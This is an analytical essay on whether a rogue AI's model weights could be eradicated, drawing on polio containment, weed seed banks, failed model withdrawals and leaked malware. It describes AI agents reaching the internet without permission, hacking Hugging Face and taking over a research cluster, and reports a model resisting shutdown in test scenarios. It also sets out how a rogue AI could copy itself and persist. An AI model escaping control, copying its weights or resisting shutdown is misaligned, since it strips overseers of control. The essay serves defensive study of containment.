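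If a developer releases an open-weight model as safe and someone later removes its safeguards, the model resembles a vaccine strain that reverts to a harmful form. In both cases the danger arises after the release, which may still have been a good decision. The oral vaccine helped to reduce polio cases by more than 99.9%, and open models have many legitimate uses.

The resemblance has limits. Vaccine virus reverts by chance as it spreads, and high vaccination rates leave it few people to spread through. Altering a model usually takes a deliberate decision, but one person can do it on a single computer, even if everyone else behaves responsibly. Others can then copy the altered weights without repeating the work. Vaccines are also easier to withdraw. Health ministries bought and distributed the old doses, so they knew roughly where to look for them. Any vial they missed would eventually lose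 its potency, whereas a downloaded model file does not expire.

### People who carry the virus for years

Some people with inherited immune deficiencies cannot clear the virus in oral polio vaccine. They may have no symptoms, but the virus keeps multiplying and mutating, and they shed it in their stools. This could continue long after the world stops using oral vaccine, when many of the people around them would have little immunity.

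For years, long-term carriers were mainly a theoretical source of new outbreaks. In January 2025, a person in Algeria developed paralysis from a type 1 poliovirus that was genetically linked to one from a patient with an immune deficiency. A sewage sample contained a related virus, which showed that the virus had spread further. According to the Global Commission, this is the first documented case of a circulating vaccine-derived virus that presumably came from a long-term carrier.

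Doctors have to find and treat long-term carriers, because they can't destroy this reservoir as a laboratory would destroy a vial. The Global Commission insists that doctors follow ethical rules when they do this. Pakistan has 81 sites that test patients with immune deficiencies for poliovirus. The only available antiviral, pocapavir, is limited to compassionate use, and researchers are still testing combinations of drugs and antibodies.

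A long-term carrier, like an infected dog in Chad, is closer to a running rogue system than to a stored file, but clearing the infection is harder than wiping a machine.

### Laboratories and vaccine factories

The fourth edition of WHO's Global Action Plan for Poliovirus Containment (GAPIV) is meant to prevent stored virus from escaping. Each country first lists the places that hold poliovirus. Most of these places then destroy their material or transfer it elsewhere. Only a few keep the virus, and governments designate these as "poliovirus-essential facilities" because they make vaccines or do other critical work. Auditors certify them in three stages: a certificate of participation, an interim certificate and a full certificate of containment.

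The building and its working practices are the first line of defence. *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities* (Bandyopadhyay, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes two more. High vaccination rates in the surrounding population and a suitable location should make it hard for any virus that gets out to spread.

The number of facilities fell from 102 in 30 countries in 2018 to 70 in 20 countries in August 2026, according to the Global Commission and GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026). South Africa destroyed the stocks at the only such facility in WHO's African region. *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation* reports that some of the earlier decline happened because managers decided that keeping type 2 virus was not worth the trouble of meeting the standard. A similar policy might work on companies and universities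 that hold dangerous model weights, but it would have no effect on a person the authorities did not know about.

Certification has been much slower. All the facilities are supposed to have full certificates by the end of 2026, but only three had them in November 2025 and ten by August 2026. At that pace the other 60 would need more than six years, unless some of them gave up their stocks. None of the 22 facilities in the United States has a full certificate, and the Global Commission complained that it lacked information about them. In November 2025, China's seven facilities did not even have the first-stage certificate, and Romania had no authority to oversee its one facility.

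The inventories also have gaps. *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation* notes that some regions had to raise their counts of places with type 2 material because of earlier underreporting. Laboratory staff may also be storing poliovirus without knowing it, since stool, throat and sewage samples collected for other purposes can contain live virus if they come from a time and place where the virus was present.

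Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found seven documented releases between 1988 and 2017. The table includes the clearest of these and two later ones, reported in *Risk Assessment and Virological Monitoring Following an Accidental Exposure* and *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2023).

| Year | Country | Virus | What happened |
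|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Netherlands | Wild type 1 | A vaccine factory worker infected his young son, who was not paralysed |
| 2000–2003 | India | Type 2 laboratory strain | The virus turned up in ten children with paralysis, and nobody found the source |
| 2014 | Belgium | Wild type 3 | A vaccine plant released about 10 trillion infectious particles into the sewers |
| 2017 | Netherlands | Wild type 2 | A tube came loose in a vaccine plant, and one worker shed virus for about four weeks |
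| 2018 | France | Vaccine type 3 | A spill exposed five workers, and one shed virus for less than 15 days |
| 2022 | Netherlands | Wild type 3 | Sewage monitoring led to an infected worker at a facility |

None of these incidents is known to have restarted lasting transmission. After the Belgian release, investigators found no trace of the virus in their environmental samples. In the 2022 case, Dutch scientists detected the virus in a sewage sample on 21 November. They tested all 51 employees with access to that strain and identified the infected one on 8 December. The worker went into isolation, and the scientists found no further spread.

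This record is encouraging, but it probably understates the risk. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suspect that many more incidents went undetected or unreported, because reporting rules were weak and few places tested sewage. Most of the recent releases also occurred in countries with good sanitation and high vaccination rates. The same spill would be more dangerous in a crowded city with poor sanitation, particularly after the world had stopped using oral vaccine and immunity had declined.

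Inspectors can visit a poliovirus laboratory. *Establishment of a Poliovirus Containment Program and Containment Certification Process* reports that the American containment authority made 27 visits to 18 facilities and identified improvements in areas such as hand hygiene, security and emergency response. Inspectors could check the weights of an unpublished model in a company's data centre in the same way. This would not work for published weights, because there is no register of the disks that hold them, their owners have no duty to declare them, and no equivalent of sewage testing would detect a copy that is not running. Ten of the 70 known poliovirus sites have been certified, which gives little reason to think that anyone could certify thousands of disks in unknown locations.

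### Viruses that came back from a freezer or a published sequence

None of the known laboratory releases of poliovirus led to its lasting return. Influenza shows what can happen when a stored virus escapes and R is well above 1. The H1N1 strain circulating in people disappeared in 1957, when another type of influenza replaced it. In May 1977 H1N1 reappeared in north-eastern China. By the end of the year it was spreading in the Soviet Union, and it then spread around the world. Most of those who fell ill were young, because nobody born after 1957 had been exposed to the virus, and their illness was usually mild.

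The main evidence that someone had kept the H1N1 virus in a freezer is that its genes were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate quickly, so 20 years of spreading unnoticed would have changed it a great deal.

How the 1977 H1N1 virus got out is still disputed. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release during laboratory work as established. It notes that many of the 1977 samples were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of virus weakened for a live vaccine. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* allows for either a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says that nobody has confirmed any of these theories. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling,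 and the Art of Risk Assessment* gives circumstantial support for the vaccine theory. It describes a WHO meeting in April 1976 where experts urged extreme caution with live vaccines based on a new H1N1 strain, after reports that several investigators planned to make them.

All the leading explanations start with stored virus, and they differ mostly over who took it out of storage and why. The answer matters for prevention. Better containment might have stopped an accident, but it would not have stopped scientists who deliberately gave people a live virus because they thought it was safe.

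Investigators of a rogue AI would lack the kind of genetic evidence that suggested the 1977 influenza virus came from a stored sample. A running system's weights stay fixed, so they may still be identical to the original file after a hundred rounds of copying. If a rogue model reappeared after two years without detected activity, investigators could not tell from its weights whether someone had restarted a stored copy or defenders had missed a running one. They might be able to tell from memory files or server logs, if those survived.

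Smallpox also returned from a laboratory, but it infected only two people. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease. She worked above a laboratory that was studying the virus, and how it reached her remains disputed. She died in September. Her mother also fell ill but recovered, and the outbreak ended after health workers traced and isolated their contacts. The case led to tighter controls and fewer laboratories holding the virus.

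When smallpox returned in Birmingham, it caused two cases, while the return of influenza caused a worldwide epidemic. Smallpox was easier to stop because its symptoms were distinctive, it spread more slowly, and an effective vaccine worked even when given shortly after exposure.

Laboratories do not always know when they are receiving a dangerous virus. In 2005 an organisation that sends out test samples accidentally sent laboratories in 18 countries H2N2 influenza, which had stopped spreading among people in 1968. Health agencies were able to tell the laboratories to destroy the samples because the distributor knew where it had sent them. The publisher of an open model usually does not know where copies have gone.

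Destroying every sample of a virus would still leave its genetic sequence. In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer of the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had built poliovirus from its published sequence. They ordered short pieces of DNA, joined them into a copy of the whole genome and converted this into RNA, the form the virus uses. The RNA produced new virus in an extract of human cells, and this virus paralysed mice. Polio could therefore come back even after reaching extinction on the Dahlem ladder.

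The poliovirus genome is about 7,500 letters long. At two bits per letter, that is less than two kilobytes, about a millionth the size of a small AI model. But turning the sequence into a virus took a skilled team and a laboratory, whereas a small model can be restarted from its weights without either.

The closest AI equivalent of a published virus sequence is knowledge of how to train the model, but that knowledge is much less exact. A correct sequence always gives the same virus, while a new training run starts from different random numbers and usually uses somewhat different data, so it produces a similar model with different weights. The new model might be just as dangerous, but if it went rogue, it would start a new lineage.

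## Seeds in the soil and the length of weed eradication campaigns

Health authorities know where most stored poliovirus is kept, but weed seeds are scattered through the soil of whole fields, where they can survive for years and nobody can count them. People have been trying to exhaust these stocks of seed for decades, and their campaigns give some idea of how long it takes.

### How a seed bank works

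The living seeds in a patch of soil are its seed bank. It grows when plants shed seed and shrinks as seeds germinate, rot or are eaten. Many seeds are dormant, meaning they do not germinate even in good conditions, and seeds from the same plant may come out of dormancy in different years. A farmer who kills every weed in a field this summer may therefore have just as many next summer, grown from seeds that were already in the soil.

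Witchweed (*Striga asiatica*) and branched broomrape (*Orobanche ramosa*), parasites that attach to the roots of crops and other plants, are especially troublesome. A witchweed plant can produce 50,000 dust-like seeds that live for a decade or more, according to Hobby Farms' *Taking Control of Witchweed*. Broomrape sets seed less than two weeks after it emerges, too soon for inspectors to find and kill the plants over a large area.

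If no new seeds arrive and a constant share germinates or dies each year, the seed bank shrinks exponentially:

viable seeds after t years = seeds at the start × 2^(−t / half-life)

Plant Health Australia's *Eradication of red witchweed on track* reports that witchweed can produce over a million seeds per square metre. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the seeds have a half-life of one year. Of a million seeds, about one would be expected to remain after 20 years, and the expected number would take more than four further years to fall below 0.05. A hectare at that density would start with 10,000 times as many seeds but need only about 13 more years. Doubling the half-life would double the total time.

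If a single plant goes unnoticed in year 20 and sheds 50,000 seeds on that square metre, the campaign loses nearly 16 years of progress there.

The half-life varies widely between species. In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried bottles of seeds in moist sand in Michigan for his successors to dig up. The seeds of most species were dead within 60 years, but some mullein (*Verbascum*) seeds survived much longer. *The 120-yr period for Dr. Beal's seed viability experiment* (Telewski and Zeevaart, 2002) reports that 25 of the 50 mullein seeds in one bottle germinated after 120 years. In another bottle, 20 of 50 germinated after 141 years. If all the seeds were alive at first and died at a constant rate, their half-life was roughly 107 to 120 years. At that rate, 50 live seeds would take six or seven centuries to fall to one. The bottles protected the seeds from ploughs and animals, so seeds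 in a field would probably not last as long.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to confirm that a seed bank is empty. A mallow seed buried for 120 years germinated after six weeks of cold treatment, so a seed that fails one test may still be alive. Beal's inventory also listed common mullein as the only mullein in the bottles, but Michigan State University (2023) reports that moth mullein came up, presumably because of a mix-up when he filled them.

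### Witchweed in the Carolinas

Witchweed first turned up in the western hemisphere in July 1956, in a North Carolina corn field. The US Congress began paying for its eradication the next year and still does. Over the decades, inspectors found it on more than 432,000 acres in the two Carolinas, according to *Overview and status of the witchweed (striga asiatica) eradication program* (2011). The campaign cost more than $250 million in its first 50 years.

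The witchweed campaign had an unusually effective tool in ethylene gas. Witchweed seeds normally wait for a chemical signal from a nearby root before germinating, but ethylene also makes them germinate, and without a host the seedlings die. *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, Cacho and colleagues, 2011) cites one infestation that was eradicated in about three years using ethylene and treatments to stop plants reproducing.

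Progress over the whole area has been much slower. USDA APHIS (2003), the American plant health agency, said in a March 2003 factsheet that the campaign had cleared 99% of the infested land. In 2010, with about 2,000 acres left, the agency's Alan Tasker said, "We're 99 percent of the way there." USDA APHIS's draft map *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area* (2024) lists 1,182 infested acres at 92 sites. Inspectors were still surveying another 1,349 acres to confirm that the seeds were gone.

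If the totals are comparable, the infested area halved about every seven years up to 2010 and has been halving about every 18 years since. The easiest sites were presumably cleared first. The campaign has been very successful at limiting damage to farming, but after almost 70 years it has not eradicated the weed.

### Broomrape in South Australia

South Australia gave up sooner on a smaller infestation of broomrape. Officials used methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, to destroy a patch found in 1992, but 22 more patches turned up within 15 kilometres over the next seven years. By 2008 there were 260, covering 7,450 hectares, less than a twentieth of the area where witchweed had appeared in the Carolinas.

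Ethylene does not work on broomrape seeds. Methyl bromide does, but treating the whole area would have cost A$149 million, at about A$20,000 per hectare. So farmers mostly tried to starve the parasite by removing the plants it lives on, and waited for the seeds to die. Removing those plants was hardest when a field was in pasture, because herbicides that killed the host weeds also killed useful legumes.

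The programme counted a site as eradicated after 12 years without a plant. Surveyors had seen no broomrape for at least a year on 78% of the infested area in 2008, which might have suggested that the end was close. But Panetta and colleagues looked at how often such sites relapsed. They fitted this curve to the records:

chance of relapse in a year = 0.204 − 0.098 × ln(years without plants)

A site that had been clear for one year had about a 20% chance of relapse, and a site that had been clear for five years had about a 5% chance. The curve implies that 47% of sites with one clear year would relapse before reaching twelve. The curve fits the records only loosely, and no site had been clear for more than nine years, so the estimates for later years are partly guesswork.

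Using these relapse rates, Panetta and colleagues estimated that eradicating broomrape would take another 62 years on average, or 22 at best. For chromolaena, a shrub in north Queensland, the average estimate was 248 years. Crews there had not visited some sites consistently, and only about 12% of active infestations became clear each year, compared with 70% for broomrape. Faster seed death would have done little to speed up chromolaena's eradication while so many living plants kept producing new seeds.

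After an independent review of the broomrape programme came out in May 2011, Australia told other countries that eradication was "no longer technically feasible" in *Update on branched broomrape in South Australia*, a notice under the International Plant Protection Convention. Australia also said that the seeds could survive for at least 12 years, so even the programme's long waiting period might have been too short. In July 2012 the government began a two-year transition to managing the weed instead, according to Plant Health Australia's *Branched broomrape*. The campaign had cost around A$42 million by then, according to *Broomrape History* from PIRSA, the state's agriculture department.

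Money and patience probably mattered as well as technical feasibility. The forecast was for 62 more years, and the witchweed campaign has already lasted longer than that. Australian farm industries had no duty to help pay, because weeds fell outside the national cost-sharing agreements, according to Plant Health Australia's *National Transition to Management Plan*.

### Area and undiscovered patches

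Small infestations are much easier to eradicate than large ones. Rejmánek and Pitcairn compared about 50 eradication attempts in California. According to a summary of the Californian evidence by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), eradication almost always succeeded on infestations of about one hectare, but succeeded on about 30% of those between 1 and 100 hectares and 25% of those between 100 and 1,000. A million weeds in one garden can be easier to eradicate than a thousand spread over a district, because people have to search the whole district every year.

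An Australian campaign against witchweed fits this pattern. Surveyors found the weed on eight neighbouring properties near Mackay in Queensland, and a joint programme began in 2015. *Ding dong the witch is (nearly) dead*, a progress report, states that only 2.2 hectares remained under active treatment and that the managers expected to finish by June 2025.

The known area of a weed invasion may be only part of its true area. Weed specialists distinguish delimitation, which is finding an invasion's full extent, from extirpation, which is removing each infestation. *Improving decisions for invasive species management* (Burgman, 2013) describes a graph that Panetta and Lawes developed to track both. A programme can do very well on extirpation and still fail because it keeps discovering new patches.

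Surveyors were unlikely to find the full extent of the broomrape infestation unless the newly discovered area shrank by at least half each year. If they find 1,000 hectares this year, another 1,000 are still to come if discoveries halve annually, or 9,000 if discoveries shrink by only 10% a year. The forecast of 62 years may have been too short because it assumed that all the infested land had already been found.

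### When to stop searching

Once surveys find nothing, managers have to decide how long to wait before ending a campaign. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, report that weed programmes often wait three to five years. That would have been risky for broomrape, because on the relapse curve above, about 23% of sites clear for three years would still relapse, as would about 9% of those clear for five.

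Regan and colleagues proposed in 2006 that managers choose the stopping time by weighing two costs. Further surveys waste money if the weed has already gone, but a survivor that they miss can spread again unnoticed. The best number of empty surveys, n, is the one that makes the total expected cost lowest:

expected cost = n × cost of one survey + P(n) × cost of missing a survivor

Here P(n) is the chance that the weed is still present after n surveys in a row have found nothing. If that chance was 50% at the start, each survey would find a survivor with probability d, and survivors do not die out unaided, then:

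P(n) = (1 − d)^n / (1 + (1 − d)^n)

The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Chance that one survey finds a survivor | Cost of missing a survivor, in surveys | Best number of empty surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 5 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 7 |
| 20% | 100 | 13 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 24 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 206 |

When surveys detect the weed reliably, even a tenfold increase in the possible damage justifies only two more surveys. Poor detection makes a much larger difference. Dormancy is one cause of poor detection, since surveyors look for plants and miss a site that has only seeds. If a survey has only a 1% chance of detecting the weed, finding nothing is such weak evidence that managers should either not survey at all or keep surveying for two centuries, depending on how much damage a surviving weed could do.

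The starting chance of success also matters, and it depends on how thorough the removal was. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of managers who are already 90% sure of success. They need a search with a 53% chance of finding any survivors to become 95% sure, and one with a 91% chance to become 99% sure.

In practice, managers have to estimate these chances, and reasonable methods can give different answers. Regan and colleagues used data on bitterweed and found that managers should declare success after three years without a sighting. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, used the same data but estimated the chance of survival from the pattern of past sightings, and arrived at 11 years.

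### From seeds to files

Officials who could detect only running systems would be in much the same position as surveyors who can see plants but not buried seeds. In the earlier model of rogue AI, each stored copy had a 1% chance per year of being restarted. If 100 copies survived, at least one would be restarted in about 63% of years. A decade with no detected restarts would therefore be strong evidence against a stock of that size, but almost no evidence against a single copy. Officials who began with a 50% belief that one copy survived should still put the chance at about 47% after ten such years, assuming that nobody had deleted it.

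A restarted AI system that saves new copies of itself is like a weed that sets seed. Inspectors have less than two weeks to find broomrape before it sets seed, which is already too little time. A running AI system could copy a two-gigabyte model to another disk in seconds.

Ethylene has no good equivalent for stored weights, because restarting a model doesn't use up the file the way germination uses up a seed. If defenders tricked someone into restarting a copy on a monitored machine, they might learn who had it, but they would still have to seize the disk to reduce the number of stored copies.

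Seeds also die eventually on their own, though mullein seeds take centuries, whereas people can preserve a file indefinitely by recopying it. The broomrape programme's 12-year rule was based on the assumption that no seed would survive longer than that. Files have no maximum lifespan, so officials can't set a similar waiting period before declaring a network or a country clear.

Defenders have one advantage over weed inspectors, because a file of model weights stays inactive until a person or program loads it. Witchweed seed needs only a nearby root to sprout, so a farmer can trigger it unintentionally by planting corn.

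## How long copies of model weights survive and whether they can be recalled

In the earlier model of rogue AI, defenders had to wait about 18 years if half the stored copies disappeared every two years, and more than a century if the half-life was ten years. Nobody has measured the half-life of real model weights. The best evidence comes from attempts to withdraw published models and research on how disks, torrents and web pages fail.

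### Where the copies are

Most published weights are on public hubs. Hugging Face is the best known, and Alibaba's ModelScope carries many of the same models for users in China. Some developers also publish by torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. Mistral AI released its first model this way in 2023, and xAI did the same with Grok-1 in 2024. A hub can delete its own copy, but no company can stop a torrent while people keep sharing the file.

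Download counts are a poor guide to how many copies exist. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year but at most one lasting copy. A copy handed to a colleague on a disk is not counted at all. Hugging Face's software also saves what it fetches in a cache folder, and a backup program may copy that folder to a company server. As a result, some people have models they no longer remember downloading.

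Developers can also lose track of copies on their own systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company set out to shut down the family of experimental models mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work involving these models and locked down the weights. Six days later, on 29 July, they found another checkpoint from the same family on OpenAI's systems and shut that down as well.

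### Attempts to withdraw a model

At least five times since 2022, a developer or host has tried to withdraw a well-known model after other people had obtained its weights. The table lists the authority each one had and what happened to the copies.

| Model | Who withdrew it | Authority | First copy elsewhere | Where people could still get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan (2022) | Hugging Face | Control of its own site | Exact time unclear | Internet Archive, including by torrent |
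| LLaMA (2023) | Meta | Research-only licence and a disputed copyright claim | Before Meta's first notice | Torrents and converted copies on Hugging Face |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Microsoft | Control of its own pages | Within about a day | Hugging Face |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | Runway | Control of its own page | Before the removal | A volunteer mirror on Hugging Face |
| VibeVoice-Large (2025) | Microsoft | Control of its own pages | Within days | Hugging Face |

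The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-4chan, a language model, on posts from 4chan's politics board, and it reproduced the board's racist abuse. Hugging Face blocked downloads within days, but the documentation for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models, later included directions for finding it elsewhere.

Meta had the strongest legal position of the five. It gave LLaMA only to researchers it approved, but someone posted a torrent of the weights a week after the announcement. Meta then sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code. The notices could get particular pages removed, but they could not stop people from sharing the torrent. It was also unclear whether copyright covers weights, since an automated process produces them.

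Microsoft's researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. They had released the largest version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so the people who put it back online did so legally. That version has 141 billion parameters and takes up about 282 gigabytes. A one-gigabit connection can download it in under 40 minutes, so a recall would have had to start almost immediately to prevent full copies from spreading.

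The case for withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was more serious. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train such models, included links to child sexual abuse images. It recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models that were based on version 1.5 and lacked safeguards. Runway removed the model's original page in August 2024 without giving a reason. By then people had built many other models from the same weights.

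Microsoft said that people had used its speech generator, VibeVoice, in ways it had not intended. Adapters have proved just as hard to remove. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000.

None of these attempts removed a model from circulation, but they are a biased sample. Journalists report a withdrawal when people defy it, and many obscure models probably vanish without anyone trying to save them. The owners also made limited efforts, and none is known to have pursued people who kept a copy. A law against possessing a rogue model's weights would probably remove them from the large hubs and most companies. It would have much less effect on copies kept on private disks, and the people willing to break it might be the ones most likely to restart the model.

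### How fast copies disappear

Disk failure removes copies slowly. The backup company Backblaze reported that 1.57% of its hard drives failed in 2024. At that rate, half of a set of copies would still survive after about 44 years. Home disks may fail sooner, and drives fail more often as they age. Flash memory gradually loses its charge without power. The industry standard requires a fully worn consumer drive to keep its data for only one year unplugged, although a lightly used one should last much longer.

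People probably delete far more copies than hardware failures destroy, because large models take up space and newer ones replace them. If holders replaced their computers every five years and half of them transferred the old model to the new machine, the half-life of the copies would be five years or less, however reliable the disks were.

Torrents can become unavailable within weeks. In a 2005 study of BitTorrent, Pouwelse and colleagues found that only 17% of users stayed online for more than an hour after finishing a download, and only 3.1% for more than ten hours. Kaune and colleagues reported in 2010 that 38% of torrents became unavailable within the first month. They also found that availability came and went in cycles, and that 23.5% of users in torrents with no complete copy online could still finish, because other users together had all the pieces. An unavailable torrent may therefore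 become available again when one person reconnects a disk that holds the missing pieces.

Web pages last longer on average. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later, which implies a half-life of about 14.5 years if the loss was steady. But a dead link shows only that an address has stopped working. Runway's page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, went offline while the model remained easy to find.

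These studies measure different things, and none tracked model weights, but they suggest that copies nobody maintains have a half-life of between a few years and a few decades. The two-year figure in the earlier model would then be optimistic for defenders, except perhaps for models that few people wanted.

### How one archive offsets thousands of losses

A maintained archive changes the calculation because someone repairs it. Suppose an archive keeps three copies on separate disks, checks them every month and replaces any that have failed. It loses the model only if all three fail in the same month. At Backblaze's failure rate, and if the disks fail independently:

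chance of losing the model in a year = 12 × (0.0157 / 12)³ ≈ 0.000000027

That is about once in 37 million years. A fire, a bankruptcy or a decision to delete the files would come much sooner, so the figure is unrealistic as a forecast, but it shows that ordinary wear hardly threatens an archive that somebody maintains. If 1,000 copies were neglected and had a two-year half-life, their number would fall to about one after 20 years.

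If the archive is public, it also replaces copies that other people lose. Suppose that 100 people download the model each year and their copies have a half-life of two years, or a mean life of 2.9 years. The number of copies outside the archive then settles at:

100 new copies a year × 2.9 years ≈ 290 copies

Over 30 years about 3,000 copies would disappear, but the stock would be the same size at the end as at the beginning. Seizing a few hundred private copies would achieve little until defenders closed the archive. A closed archive with good security adds no copies to circulation, but a single leak from it could replenish them all.

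### Companies that keep weights on purpose

Some archives exist because a company has promised to maintain them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of all models it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a small, low-cost step. Storing a retired model is cheap, whereas the cost of keeping models available to users rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

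When Anthropic retires a model, it therefore stops running it but keeps a stored copy. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic kept this model in use because it was popular, an exception to its usual complete shutdown, and made no similar commitment for later models.

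Anthropic's reasons include the wishes of users, research on old models, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when it had no other options, its aversion to shutdown led to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". The company hopes that handling retirement differently will make such behaviour less likely.

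If that is right, a policy of deleting every retired model could backfire. A model that expected deletion might have more reason to copy itself, and defenders would then face an unknown number of unguarded copies instead of one guarded copy. The evidence is thin because it comes from invented scenarios, and nobody has shown that promising to preserve weights changes how a model behaves.

The pledge makes no exception for a model that goes rogue. It also doesn't specify who would look after the weights if Anthropic closed. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for others to take them over until they are safe to release. People trying to eradicate a rogue AI would want to know who decided that the weights were safe, because a mistaken release would spread copies from a guarded archive to disks all over the world. A bankrupt developer's creditors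 might also prefer to sell the weights, since they would be valuable.

### Decommissioning and deletion orders

A developer can take a model out of service if it controls every copy, but not once the weights are public. This risk is known as non-decommissionability. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI risks, applies the term to leaked models as well as published ones.

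The term refers to the developer's loss of control over copies, however long they last. An unpopular model could disappear because everyone who had a copy deleted it, even though the developer couldn't make them do so. This is a problem for eradication because the developer could neither speed up the deletions nor confirm them.

PromptRiskDB suggests cleaning the training data, verifying AI files and signing code to counter related attacks. Cleaning the data might make a model less dangerous before its release. A digital signature lets users check that a file is genuine and unaltered. None of these measures would recall a copy that somebody had already downloaded.

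Governments can order companies to delete models, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done so several times. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage app maker that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The company had 90 days to delete the resulting models and algorithms and confirm the deletion under oath. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial-recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

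Such orders can work when a company holds the only copies and fears the penalty for lying. But the FTC's authority in these cases came from consumer-protection law, and a dangerous model may not involve unfair or deceptive treatment of customers. A sworn statement is also much weaker than the proof that Barnett thinks rival governments would want. An order against a developer does not bind a stranger who has downloaded the weights, particularly one in another country. Investigators may also want to preserve a rogue model, at least for a while, as evidence of what went wrong.

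OpenAI moved the checkpoints of its experimental models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began "rekeying" them, which presumably means changing the encryption keys. New keys protect the copies that OpenAI still holds, but they would not stop someone from using a copy already taken along with the old key.

### Whether weights left OpenAI in July 2026

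The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* called on OpenAI to show that the AI had not copied itself to someone else's computer, and said that companies should have to show this whenever an AI escapes its test environment. The post conceded that an escape of the weights "doesn't seem all that likely" in this case.

OpenAI's published accounts do not establish whether any model weights were stolen. Its technical report describes the agents taking credentials, source code and private datasets, mostly from Hugging Face. The report does not list model weights among the stolen data, but it does not rule out their theft. OpenAI's shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company quarantined the main model's weights and is tightening access to weights in general, but a careful company would do both even if no copy had been stolen.

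Elsewhere, the technical report states that OpenAI found no evidence of another workload running a software image that the agents had tampered with. It includes no similar statement about weights, but this omission is weak evidence of a leak, since the investigators may have seen nothing to suggest one.

The agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the intrusion. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research computing cluster and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a cloud storage service. The report does not say whether any of these gave access to the storage that held model weights.

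There is also good reason to doubt that the agents took any weights. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how an automated test scored its answers. Copying weights would not have helped with that. The size of the files also makes copying less likely. One of the larger thefts that OpenAI described was a 731-megabyte dataset. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, nearly 1,400 times as large.

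The independent investigation could not check this directly. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the period under review, though almost all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. On either account, their review ended six days before the agents took over the research cluster, and it excluded OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI (2026) says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of what the models did inside its network, but the published reports include no separate findings from CrowdStrike.

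OpenAI could provide stronger evidence without revealing much about the model. Investigators could add up all the data that left its research network between May and July and compare the total with the size of the smallest usable version of the weights, allowing for compression. If the total was smaller, no complete copy could have left by that route. They would need records from equipment that the agents could not alter, because the agents had gained control of some of the systems involved.

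If too much data had left for that test to be conclusive, investigators would have to examine individual transfers, and some doubt might remain. A commenter on the blog post argues that anyone with enough fast memory to run a large model would notice if something were using all of it. That may be true of a copy running on a well-managed machine, but a stored copy doesn't use that memory.

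## What happened after malware source code leaked

Malware is the closest digital precedent for a dangerous file that outlasts its first users. Programmers write malware as source code, text they can read and edit, and a compiler turns it into a working program. Criminal groups usually keep the source code secret, because anyone who has it can build the program, improve it and sell the result.

Source code leaked for the banking trojan Zeus in 2011, the botnet program Mirai in 2016 and the Babuk ransomware in 2021. Other criminals used all three to build their own malware. Police could arrest people and seize servers, but they could not take back the leaked code.

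### Zeus

Zeus stole money from online bank accounts. In 2010 the FBI arrested more than 90 suspected members of a ring that had used it to try to steal over $70 million, according to the security company Radware. Late that year, Zeus's author, Evgeniy Bogachev, appeared to retire. The journalist Brian Krebs's *ZeuS Source Code for Sale. Got $100,000?* (2011) reported that Bogachev had handed the source code to the author of a rival trojan. A third party also seemed to be offering it for sale.

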